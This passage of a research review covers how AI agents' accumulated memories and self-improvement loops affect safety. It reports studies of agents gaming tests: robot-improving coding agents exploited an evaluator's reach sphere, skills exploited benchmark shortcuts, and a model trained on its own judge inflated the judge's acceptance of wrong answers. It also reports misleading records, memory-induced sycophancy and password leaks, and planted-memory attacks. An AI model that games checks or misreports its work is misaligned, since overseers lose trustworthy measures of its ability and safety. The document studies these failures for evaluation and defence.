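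Learning also helped the agents complete more of the test tasks (47.2%, compared with 35.7% for the matched agents). Some of the difference in safety may therefore arise because the matched agents sometimes didn't get far enough in a task to do harm.

Tools and skills were the riskiest part to update, with failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private information only if the agent requested it. Such faults are hard to spot from an agent's reasoning. A monitor that read Kimi's reasoning caught about 90% of harmful outputs after updates to instructions or memory, but only 55% after updates to tools and skills.

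### Planted memories and biased feedback

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that start with misleading memories planted among correct ones. It has 108 cases in which a user asks for advice, on subjects such as health and money, and 83 in which an agent completes a workflow with tools such as email. A typical misleading memory is mostly true but leaves out a warning. One example is a note that coffee relieved a headache, with no mention of how much is safe.

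Each case has three rounds of related requests, and the agent's reply enters its memory after every round. In one version of the trial, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises cautious answers. These are the average attack success rates for the nine models.

| Type of case | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
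| Workflows, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

The high rates in round 1 can't come from accumulated experience, because the agent hasn't saved anything yet. The planted memories probably cause much of the problem in the advice cases. Saving more replies made no clear difference in those cases unless the user also gave biased feedback, which added about 10 points by round 3.

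The workflow results are harder to interpret. Failures rose in later rounds even without feedback, but they rose just as much in two models that had no memory, so the later requests may simply be harder. Biased feedback still made the round 3 result about 6 points worse, which is some evidence that the user's reactions matter in these cases too.

Safety instructions in the prompt reduced first-round failures in the advice cases from 76.2% to 55.5% but barely helped in the workflows. Xie and colleagues also gave agents a tool for correcting their memories and, in the advice cases, web search. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round failures then fell from 67% to 19% for advice and from 75% to 54% for workflows. A developer can reduce the harm from bad memories without deleting all of the agent's memory, provided that the agent recognises which entries are wrong, but most models became worse at recognising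 them over the three rounds.

### How the trials differ

The studies measure different things, so their failure rates aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Length of learning | Source of feedback | Baseline | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 106 to 812 harmless tasks | Mostly the agent's own assessment | Same model before learning | None in the main trials |
| Shao and colleagues | Up to 200 training steps or 100 customer requests | Task results and simulated customers | Same system before learning, except for tools | Only in the test with hidden malicious code |
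| Das and colleagues | Five tasks per sequence | A language model judging task completion | Matched agent that never learned | None, but a search looked for failures |
| Xie and colleagues | Three rounds per case | Simulated user who rewards shortcuts | Same case without memory, for some models | Planted misleading memories |

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence about the ordinary accumulation of experience, because no attacker or user pushed their agents towards unsafe behaviour. Das and colleagues have the most realistic tasks, in which the same private record may be right to share with an insurer and wrong to share with a friend, but their learning phase is very short. Xie and colleagues test how agents handle a memory that has already gone wrong, so their high failure rates don't estimate how often a normal user's assistant would fail.

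None of these trials followed agents through months of real use. Someone who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day would reach 800 tasks in 40 days, and those tasks would be more varied than a fixed set of web exercises. Users also correct mistakes, change their minds and delete memories. Their corrections might restore some of the agent's caution or teach it to stop asking for permission. Developers may also replace the underlying model during that time but keep the user's stored memories, and these trials don't test how a new model behaves with memories an older one wrote.

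The trials also provide little evidence of how much results vary between users. In the customer-service simulation, the collapse followed a single refund, so two identical agents could end up behaving very differently because of one early event. An average over a few runs wouldn't show how common such cases are. To find out, a developer would need to follow many copies of the same agent with different users and keep testing an unchanged copy alongside them.

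## Experiments that separate the effect of memory from the effect of the model

When an agent handles someone's email for a year, its memory grows and its work changes, and either could affect its behaviour. Al-Tawaha and colleagues encountered this problem when they gave an email agent 1,867 messages, in order, from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The messages dated from January 2000 to August 2001. They counted the replies that leaked private information, made unauthorised commitments or were unsafe in some other way. Violations accumulated for the agent with memory, but also for an agent without it. As Enron approached collapse, its employees sent more emails on increasingly sensitive topics, so any agent had more opportunities to commit violations.

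Running agents with and without memory on the same emails helps separate the effect of memory from the effect of the model. On the streams Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared, the agents with memory committed more violations than the one without. But even if that gap widened over a stream, it wouldn't show that memory becomes more dangerous as it grows, because the later emails might be more sensitive, and a small memory might also do more harm on those. To measure the effect of growth, a tester has to use the same test emails at each memory size.

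### Probing frozen memories

Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They started with an empty memory and had the agent process the first ℓ interactions, for example 200 emails.
2. They froze the resulting memory as a snapshot.
3. They ran a fixed set of probes against the snapshot in read-only mode.
4. They ran the same probes on the same model, with the same settings, but withheld the memory. This is the no-memory control.
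5. They repeated the test with longer stretches of the history.

They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had retrieved. The rate for a memory design *a* after ℓ interactions is

q_a(ℓ) = average of U_a(x, ℓ) over all probes x

where U is 1 if probe x produces such a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 15 of 40 probes get an unsafe reply with memory. If two of those also get an unsafe reply without memory, and one contains nothing traceable to the retrieved text, 12 remain and q is 0.30.

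In one case, an employee asked what severance pay to expect. The memory system had merged two colleagues' payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a summary giving a range for European staff. The agent promised the employee £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither original email.

The measure leaves out probes that memory made safer. It can also count chance differences as harm caused by memory. If a probe gets an unsafe reply one time in five regardless of memory, 16% of paired runs (0.2 × 0.8) will be unsafe with memory and safe without it. Another 16% will show the reverse, but q does not count them. Tracing the content should remove many of these chance differences. To measure the net effect of memory, a tester still needs to count changes in both directions, as in a paired comparison of two model versions.

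### Eight memory designs

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. They ran 40 probes after every 200 interactions.

The rate usually rose as the memory grew. On the synthetic streams, designs that search the whole history for related material reached about 0.3 to 0.5, while a design that keeps only the most recent items mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Designs that often retrieve summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieve the original text. On Enron, the rates were lower but the designs ranked in the same order.

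A broad search is risky when many people have similar problems. The medical practice has 13 overlapping patient stories, so a question from one patient with diabetes can bring up another patient's records. But the eight designs differ in many ways, so comparing them can only suggest which features matter. A stronger test would take one design and change only how far back it searches.

These rates don't predict how often an office assistant would fail. Al-Tawaha and colleagues drew one set of probes at random and another from requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot run. Rates rose with memory on both sets but were higher on the failure-prone one. With 40 probes, a rate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints are weak evidence of a real change.

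The order of events could also explain the rise, for instance if later emails corrected earlier ones. To test this, Al-Tawaha and colleagues rebuilt the memories from shuffled histories, first moving whole blocks of 50 interactions and then shuffling every interaction individually. The upward trend largely remained after the block shuffle, and several designs still got worse with more memory after the full shuffle. The accumulated content therefore seems to matter more than its order. The exception was MemTree, which merges related items into a tree of summaries. Its violation rate fell substantially under the full shuffle, so the order in which it receives information affects what it later retrieves.

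### When the judge reacts to memory

The judge agreed with human annotations on 91% of the 855 audited pairs, but it flagged too many violations. It labelled 161 pairs as memory-induced violations, and the human annotator agreed with only 81 of them. The annotator confirmed 62% of these labels for the medical practice, 67% for Enron and only 29% for the registrar. In one case, the judge flagged the agent for revealing a patient's information when the reply never mentioned that patient. The judge missed none of the violations that the human found, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues treat their rates as upper limits.

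Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rate equally at every memory size and so can't create a false upward trend. But in their audit, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe replies written without memory (35 of 772) and 16.5% of those written with it (112 of 678). If memory makes false alarms more likely, they might also become more common as memory grows. Auditing the judge separately at each memory size would show whether they do.

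The Enron results are less vulnerable to this problem because the judge wrongly flagged only 2 of the 186 replies written with memory in the audited mailbox. Tests that need no judge avoid the problem altogether.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran such tests on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on the user's own computer and store their memory in text files. Each of 20 probes asked the agent to repeat a routine job, such as checking that a service was working. The agent's memory contained its own note on how to do the job, and following the note could expose a password. They surrounded the note with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of harmless conversation with software developers, then used canaries to check whether the password leaked.

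Violations increased with the amount of surrounding text in all seven combinations of model and platform. They rose most for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6, and no agent pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4 reached a violation rate of 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw, but a difference of four probes is weak evidence that the platforms differ.

The note stayed the same, so the extra text must have caused the increase. The text may have distracted the agents from their safety instructions. Its many mentions of configurations and services may also have made handling passwords seem routine. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the amount of text and the number of these mentions grew together. Padding the memory with the same number of tokens about cooking would help to separate them.

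### Predicting a violation before the reply

An agent can misuse a memory only after retrieving it, so a monitor can check the retrieved memories for signs of a problem before the agent replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in each retrieved memory. It also uses each memory's age and similarity to the request.

The monitor's recall, the share of violations it caught, was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the registrar. Its F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of alarms that were correct), were only 0.692 and 0.573. Precision follows from the other two figures:

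precision = (F1 × recall) ÷ (2 × recall − F1)

This gives a precision of about 0.54 for the medical practice and 0.40 for the registrar, so roughly 46% and 60% of their alarms were false. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs. The true precision may be lower, since the monitor's labels depended on the same error-prone judge.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where violations are rarer. If 30% of the medical test cases were violations, the monitor must have flagged about 36% of the safe cases. If only 1% of real requests would lead to a violation, 1,000 requests would set off about 363 alarms, about ten of them correct. That might be acceptable if the agent responds to an alarm by answering without its memory, since the user loses only some personalisation. Sending a third of all requests to a human reviewer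 would be much harder to justify.

### Content or length?

Withholding memory also makes the prompt shorter, and long prompts can affect a model whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues found that experience with harmless tasks made agents less safe, and they used a length-matched control to test whether longer prompts explained this. They removed the memories that an agent retrieved and used GPT-4o to expand its standing instructions by the average length of those memories. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

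| Model | BrowserART: before → memories | BrowserART: longer instructions | SafeAgentBench: before → memories | SafeAgentBench: longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 → 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 → 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 → 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 → 27.9 | 22.7 |
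| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 → 24.5 | 16.0 |

On BrowserART, memories raised the average rate by 12.2 points and longer instructions raised it by 1.4. On SafeAgentBench, memories raised the rate by 6.5 points and longer instructions lowered it by 0.7. Agents were less safe with memories than with longer instructions in all ten comparisons, which is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the decline in safety.

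However, GPT-4o lengthened the instructions by adding clarifications and constraints while preserving the original safety requirements, so the added text wasn't neutral filler. It could have made the agents more careful, which may have hidden some harm caused by length. On SafeAgentBench, two models did become slightly safer than at the start, although the differences are small enough to be chance. A better experiment would try several kinds of filler, such as unrelated prose and memories from a different kind of work.

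In some models, context unrelated to the user also increases sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. They then had five models give personal advice with and without this history, and measured how readily each model told users that they had done nothing wrong. Adding a memory profile of the user increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Synthetic conversations, not taken from any of the students, increased it by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the experiment had only switched memory on and off, all of Gemini's increase would have seemed to come from information about the user.

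The differences between models fit OpenAI's remark that memory made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse in some cases without any evidence of a broad effect.

### Memory-induced sycophancy

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for an agent's tendency to follow what it remembers of a user's beliefs or preferences when it should follow the evidence. In ordinary sycophancy, the user usually states an opinion in the current conversation, but memory-induced sycophancy can occur even when the request is neutral. For example, a user might ask whether the Great Wall can be seen from space, months after mentioning that a teacher said it could.

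Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without a misleading memory. The memory reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised its sycophancy rate, the share of answers that matched the false belief, from 24.3% to 52.3%. Memory therefore accounts for about 28 points of the 52.3% rate. A tester who hadn't also asked the questions without the memory would attribute the whole rate to it.

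Even accurate memories can mislead a model. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 75 cases in which the memory was true and relevant but didn't determine the answer. In one illustration, the user is a cardiologist who prefers treatment A for a patient whose test results favour treatment B. The user's profession is a good reason to use technical language but not to recommend treatment A.

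Accuracy fell from 96.0% (72 correct answers) without memory to 77.3% (58) with it. Ning and colleagues report that 14 correct answers became wrong, which accounts for the whole drop, so no wrong answer became right. If memory had no effect, the probability that all 14 changes would be from right to wrong is about 1 in 16,000. All 14 new answers agreed with the memory, which suggests that its content caused the errors. This agreement is weaker evidence for questions with only two plausible answers, since any change would then agree with the memory.

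Ning and colleagues selected cases that the model could answer correctly without the memory, and rewrote some to meet this condition. They used only 25 cases from each of three benchmarks, including *PersistBench* (2026), which tests for sycophancy and for memories that leak from one area of a user's life into another. The experiment shows that true memories can cause errors, but not how often they do so in practice or how often they help.

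### How a correction gets lost

Memory systems usually save short extracts instead of whole conversations, and this step can do more harm than the conversation itself. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote conversations in which a user expresses a misconception to an assistant, then asked a model a related question. They measured how often an answer that was correct without any history changed to the one the misconception suggested. These are GPT-5.2's results on moral questions:

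| What the model received | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 5.7% |
| Memories extracted by Zep | 18.1% |
| Memories extracted by MemOS | 34.3% |
| Memories extracted by Mem0 | 41.2% |

Length can't explain this pattern, because Mem0 added the least text of the three memory systems, an average of 47 tokens. Bensal and colleagues think that extraction tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. When they made the assistant argue against the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user also accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%. They also replaced Mem0's extracts with summaries of roughly the same length that recorded both sides. This reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model's score on a separate recall test rose slightly.

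The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% with the full conversation to 3.5% with Mem0. Stored information could also improve answers. When the user had been right, models using Mem0's memories correctly answered about 87% of the moral questions they had got wrong without any history.

Some agents decide for themselves what to save. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models on two agent platforms. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as a preference. In a new chat, the user requested a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent told the client to catalogue every item. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved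 it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't.

That comparison isn't a true ablation, because the agent chose which claims to save. It may have saved claims it was already inclined to believe and might have repeated without a note. Mao and colleagues also edited the stored notes of one model, MiniMax-M3, which gives better evidence of causation. Failures on follow-up questions about the same subject fell from 36.3% to 30.3% on one platform and from 37.9% to 31.6% on the other.

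Editing reduced the failure rate by six points across all runs, but MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in only about 23% of them. If editing affected only those runs, it reduced their failure rate by about 26 points. On that assumption, the notes themselves account for most of the 32-point gap.

Ning and colleagues' MemAdapter changes how the model uses stored memories without changing the memories themselves. For each memory, the model first considers tasks in which that memory might mislead it, then decides what the memory may influence in the current task. Finally, it checks its answer against those limits. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Mem0, MemAdapter reduced the sycophancy failure rate on PersistBench from 76.5% to 52.0%.

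Extra rounds of thinking alone might have produced that kind of gain, so Ning and colleagues also tested a simpler method with the same number of steps. On MemSyco-Bench, with a system that retrieves raw dialogue, average accuracy rose from 70.4% to 84.2% with the simpler method and to 89.9% with MemAdapter, so most of the improvement did not depend on MemAdapter's special procedure. A model can also end up using memory too little, much as safety training can make it refuse too often. With GPT-5.6 Sol and one memory system, accuracy on requests that called for personalisation fell from 79.7% to 70.7%.

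### When weights and memory both change

A company that retrains its model on user feedback may also let that model use a growing memory. Comparing last year's system with this year's then mixes two causes. A two-by-two test separates them by running the same probes on both sets of weights, with and without the memory. These invented figures are rates of unsafe replies:

| | Memory withheld | Memory available |
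|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 4% | 9% |
| **New weights** | 5% | 16% |

Without memory, the new weights add 1 percentage point. With the old weights, memory adds 5 points. If these effects simply added up, the new system with memory would have a rate of 10%. Its actual rate is 16%, and the remaining 6 points are called the interaction:

interaction = 16 − 9 − 5 + 4 = 6 points

Half of the 12-point increase therefore appears only when the new weights run with the memory. This could happen if training on user reactions taught the model to follow stored preferences more closely. The change would do little harm while the memory was empty, so a developer who tested the new weights without memory would see only a rise from 4% to 5%.

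The test needs more probes than a simple comparison, because the interaction combines the sampling error of four rates. With 200 independent probes in each condition, the interaction's standard error would be about 3.9 points, so an interaction of 6 points could be due to chance. With 500 probes in each condition, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the same interaction would be statistically significant. Running the same probes in all four conditions usually reduces the error further.

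The size of the interaction also depends on whether the tester assumes the effects add or multiply. In the example, memory multiplies the old model's rate by 2.25, and the new weights multiply it by 1.25. If the effects multiplied, the expected rate would be 11.25%, leaving 4.75 points unexplained. The tester should choose between the additive and multiplicative scales in advance. The additive scale is easier to interpret when the question is how many more users receive unsafe replies.

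An interaction can also be negative. Bensal and colleagues varied both the text a model received and the prompt that introduced it. These are the sycophancy rates on moral questions:

| | Plain prompt | Prompt presenting the text as memories |
|---|---|---|
| **Full conversation** | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| **Extracted memories** | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Presenting the same conversation as memories added 8.8 points, and replacing the conversation with extracts added 15.1. Making both changes added 18.6 points, 5.3 fewer than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because the two changes partly cause the same problem, for example by making a user's opinion look like an established fact.

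In a test of weights and memory, the tester also has to decide which model writes the memory. Giving both models the same memory snapshot shows how each uses existing notes, which is what matters when a company upgrades the model behind an established account. But a new model may also save different things. To include that effect, the tester has to replay the same history with each model and let each build its own memory.

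### What withholding memory can't settle

If a developer trained a model with memory always available, withholding memory puts the model in a situation it never learned to handle. Suppose the model learned in training to look up a user's allergies in stored notes and stopped asking about them. Without the notes, it might recommend a peanut dish to someone with an allergy. The test would make memory look protective, even though the model would have asked about allergies before this training. To find out whether the training created this dependence, the developer needs to compare the model with a copy trained without memory. Withholding memory can also make memory look harmful, because an agent may appear safe without its notes only because it can no longer do the job.

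If a user's complaints have been both stored as notes and used as training examples, the no-memory condition removes the notes but not what the model learned from the complaints in training. A two-by-two test with the old weights can show how much the new weights changed behaviour overall, but not how much of that change came from one user's conversations.

Withholding the whole memory also does not identify which entry caused the unsafe reply. A tester can remove entries one at a time, but this fails if two entries contain the same information and either one is enough to produce the reply. Removing only one makes no difference, so both look harmless. The tester then has to remove related entries together.

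Read-only probes also miss what happens when an agent learns from its own mistakes. In ordinary use, a bad reply may enter memory and make the next one worse, as in the customer-service simulation that collapsed soon after one well-rated refund. To study this, a tester can make two copies of a snapshot, add the bad reply to only one, and give both the same further tasks. Repeating the read-only probes on each copy shows whether a single mistake has a lasting effect.

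## Audits of published claims that a system improves itself

The agents that had learned in SEABENCH were more capable but less safe. A developer might accept that trade if the gain in ability is real, but if the gain comes from luck or a faulty grader, the updated system is less safe and no more capable. The claimed benefit of an update therefore needs checking as carefully as its safety.

Many claims that a system improves itself come from research on recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements help it improve further. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines how well the published evidence supports these claims.

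### Five kinds of claim

Chen, Zhu and Zheng use the term "improver" for the procedure that proposes changes to a system. They separate five claims that each need their own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system is better than the original | Scores for both on held-out tasks at the same budget, from a grader independent of the one that guided the updates |
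| Accumulating gains | Performance rises over successive rounds | Scores for each saved version on one fixed held-out test |
| Repeatability | The process works again from the same start | At least two complete reruns, with held-out scores and their spread |
| Better improver | A later procedure finds better changes than an earlier one | A swap test, in which both procedures work on identical copies of a system with the same budget |
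| Compounding | The improver's advantage keeps growing | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

A rising curve can't establish the fourth claim, because the system and its improver change together. Suppose two systems, A and B, both score zero, but any improver would add 10 points to A and 80 to B. If a project applies its early improver to A and its later one to B, the later improver will seem eight times as good, even if the two are identical. A swap test avoids this mistake by giving both improvers the same starting system.

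MetaRSI, one of the audited systems, passed such a test. Its updated improver added 7.2 points to a copy of the starting system, while the original improver added 4.9. In a similar test of another system, AIDE², an agent discovered by the system finished at 0.780 and an agent designed by people finished at 0.782. AIDE²'s developers called the result inconclusive.

### What the studies report

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched titles and abstracts on the preprint site arXiv, up to 17 October 2026, for "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173 records and coded the full text of the 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement loop. Ninety of these described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

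| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Product test that goes beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Product test on tasks never used to select anything | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Baseline with an equal computing budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Held-out results from two or more complete reruns | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Control run with useless feedback or proposals | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Swap test at an equal budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

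Twenty-seven studies account for the gap between 90% and 60%. Fourteen of them also used the test tasks to make a choice, such as which version to report. Five held out only part of the test that produced their main result, and eight didn't explain how the test tasks related to development. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some comparison, but most compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, or tested something else.

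The 60% is probably too high. A language model did most of the coding, and a person independently recoded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. In the corrected sample, 45% of the 22 eligible studies that claimed recursive self-improvement used tasks never involved in selection, and 14% had results from two or more reruns. With so few studies, the plausible ranges for those shares are 27% to 65% and 5% to 33%.

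The search also missed similar work that doesn't use the phrase, and companies' products that were never described in papers. Most of the records dated from September 2026 or later, so the label had only recently become common. A separate set of 20 established works had the same weakness, though. Of these, 95% tested the product beyond the development tasks, but only 25% had results from reruns. The counts cover only what papers report, so a missing test doesn't mean the claim is false or that nobody ran the test.

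None of the evaluation designs in these counts is a safety test, and the reporting standard that Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose doesn't require one. A study could meet the standard without revealing that its improved agent had stopped refusing harmful requests.

### A judge that accepted more wrong answers

A language model can train on its own judgments of its answers when nobody supplies the right ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with small Qwen3 models and school maths problems. A model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them, and training made answers like the accepted ones more likely. Zhou kept a hidden answer key out of training.

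On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance rate stayed roughly level, so rewarding accepted answers had caused the inflation.

Judges from other companies made similar mistakes, as these rates of acceptance for wrong answers show.

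| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 |

Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe this problem with a simple formula:

error in the measured gain = λ × increase in the development judge's bias

Here λ is the degree to which the final grader shares the bias of the judge that guided development. It is 0 for a grader with unrelated errors and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. Dividing the rises in the table by 25.5 gives a rough λ of 0.35 for Llama, 0.60 for Gemma and 0.77 for the larger Qwen model. A judge from another company is therefore better than the original one but far from independent. Even when the three companies' judges all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

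Changing the judge's procedure helped much more than changing the judge. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer before deciding, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The new procedure works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the smallest judge did worse with it because most of its own solutions were wrong.

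Zhou suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep their accuracy low, which made it possible for a judge to overstate that accuracy by a large amount. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. At 21% accuracy, the limit was 79 points, and Zhou measured an overstatement of 73.5. In a test with reasoning switched on, the model started at 84% accuracy and the overstatement was only 8.6 points.

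The result is still a warning for safety testing. A safety judge usually scores a reply without an answer key, and many safety questions have no single answer that the judge could write down before seeing the reply. If a developer trains a system on such a judge's verdicts, a rising safety score from that judge or a similar one is weak evidence that the system has become safer.

### Robot skills that passed their tests

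In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents improve a simulated household robot for 123 rounds. The agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, watched the robot fail, rewrote its skills and installed new models. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. Changes kept passing their tests, which included replays of earlier failures and trials on new scenes, but the robot never completed the task.

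Some of the tests were wrong. The evaluator used a sphere around the base of the arm to decide whether an object was within reach. The agents learned to park the robot so that the object was exactly at the sphere's surface, where the robot couldn't grasp it, and hundreds of recorded successes were within a millimetre of that surface. The system also accepted about two dozen changes only because they worked on replays of failures that the agents had already seen.

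A real improvement in one skill may barely raise the success rate on a long task. Suppose the robot reaches the step of grasping the jar in 10% of attempts, and finishes the task after 10% of successful grasps. If an update makes grasping 20 percentage points more reliable, success on the whole task rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2 percentage points. In Wang's experiment, a better grasp won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the robot then went five rounds without completing a task.

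The system's own records were also misleading. It registered 11 new models in the final rounds, but the robot never used any of them. Its memory listed some requests for new models as failed attempts when nobody had acted on them, and the agents then stopped making such requests. On an easier task, placing an object in a sink, most successes occurred because the robot accidentally dropped the object in. People had to make 113 repairs to the testing system, about twice the number of skill changes it accepted.

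This is one long experiment without a control group, so it can't show how often self-improving robots get stuck this way. But to anyone counting accepted changes, progress would have looked steady for several weeks.

### Gains that shrank in re-tests

The largest re-test covers agents that rewrite their prompts, skills, memories or other software while their weights stay fixed. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined the biggest reported gains on 12 benchmarks with three models. On eight of the benchmarks they found an evaluation shortcut, a simple behaviour that raised scores without the ability the benchmark was supposed to test. In one mathematics benchmark, for example, 85 of 177 questions included the option that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was right every time. A skill containing an instruction to pick it could therefore raise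 the score.

When Zeng and colleagues repaired the graders and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. They also added only one sentence of instructions, such as a rule about answer format, to the original agents. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. They chose each sentence after reading what the agents had learned, so the test shows that one rule was enough, but the agents may have learned other things too.

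On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several documents, gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained because the agents had become better at finding the right articles. On HoVer, a similar test with no shortcut, gains of about 8 to 13 points also came from better searching.

**Task order.** ReasoningBank, a memory system that stores lessons from past tasks, originally raised a web agent's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9%. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer model and found an average gain of 1.5 points over three runs, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The benchmark usually starts with easier tasks, but real users don't arrange their requests from easy to hard. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent with memory did 4.5 points worse than the agent without it. Some of its stored lessons recommended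 programming interfaces that it couldn't use because it had only a web browser.

A self-improving system may do better just because it gets more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatically rewriting an agent's harness with giving the original agent five attempts at each task. On 89 command-line tasks, the original agent averaged 68.2% with one attempt, and the rewritten harnesses averaged 67.4%. The original agent averaged 72.3% when it made five attempts and the model chose the best one.

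When software tests were available to check the attempts, the rewritten harness scored 69.7% and repeated attempts scored 82.0%. That comparison puts the rewritten harness at a disadvantage, because it got only one final attempt. With five, it scored 79.0%. A rewritten harness can also be reused on later tasks, whereas repeated attempts must be run again for each one, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that the rewritten harnesses transferred poorly to new tasks. Rewriting did help in long games with unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, it beat repeated refinement by 80% at the same budget.

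### How to check a reported gain

These audits and re-tests suggest six checks:

1. **Use held-out tasks.** Find out how the researchers chose the version they report. If they picked the best of ten versions by its benchmark score, that benchmark is no longer held out, and the best score may just be the luckiest.
2. **Use an independent grader.** Run the code, compare answers with a key, or have people check a sample. The sample should include work produced after the update, because training may have changed the grader's error rate.
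3. **Rerun the whole process.** Repeating only the final test measures noise in the test, not differences in what the system learns. Zeng and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 3.4-point difference between two methods takes about 5 learning runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on a command-line one. If the system learns from a sequence of tasks, some runs should change the order.
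4. **Give the baseline equal computing.** Let the original system use the same budget for extra attempts. Count failed proposals and calls to the judge as part of the cost of learning.
5. **Compare the system's report with its execution records.** Check that the agent used the new skill or model and that the task succeeded because of it.
6. **Put safety results beside the gain.** Run the regression suite on the exact version whose gain is being claimed, and on every rerun, since the run with the best score may not be the safest. Cursor's reported gains for Composer 1.5, for instance, came without any safety measure.

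### The checks applied to one claim

In SkillOpt-Lite, an agent repeatedly edits a written skill and keeps the edits that raise its score. Its developers reported gains of 36 to 45 points on SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing spreadsheets, including 36.3 points for GPT-5.4 nano. Zeng and colleagues re-tested the method, so most of the checks can be applied.

| Check | What is known | Result |
|---|---|---|
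| Held-out tasks | The re-test used 281 tasks that had played no part in learning | Passes in the re-test |
| Independent grader | One faulty grader both guided the edits and measured the gain | Fails |
| Full reruns | The original paper doesn't state the number of runs; the re-test made 16 with GPT-5.4 nano | Passes in the re-test |
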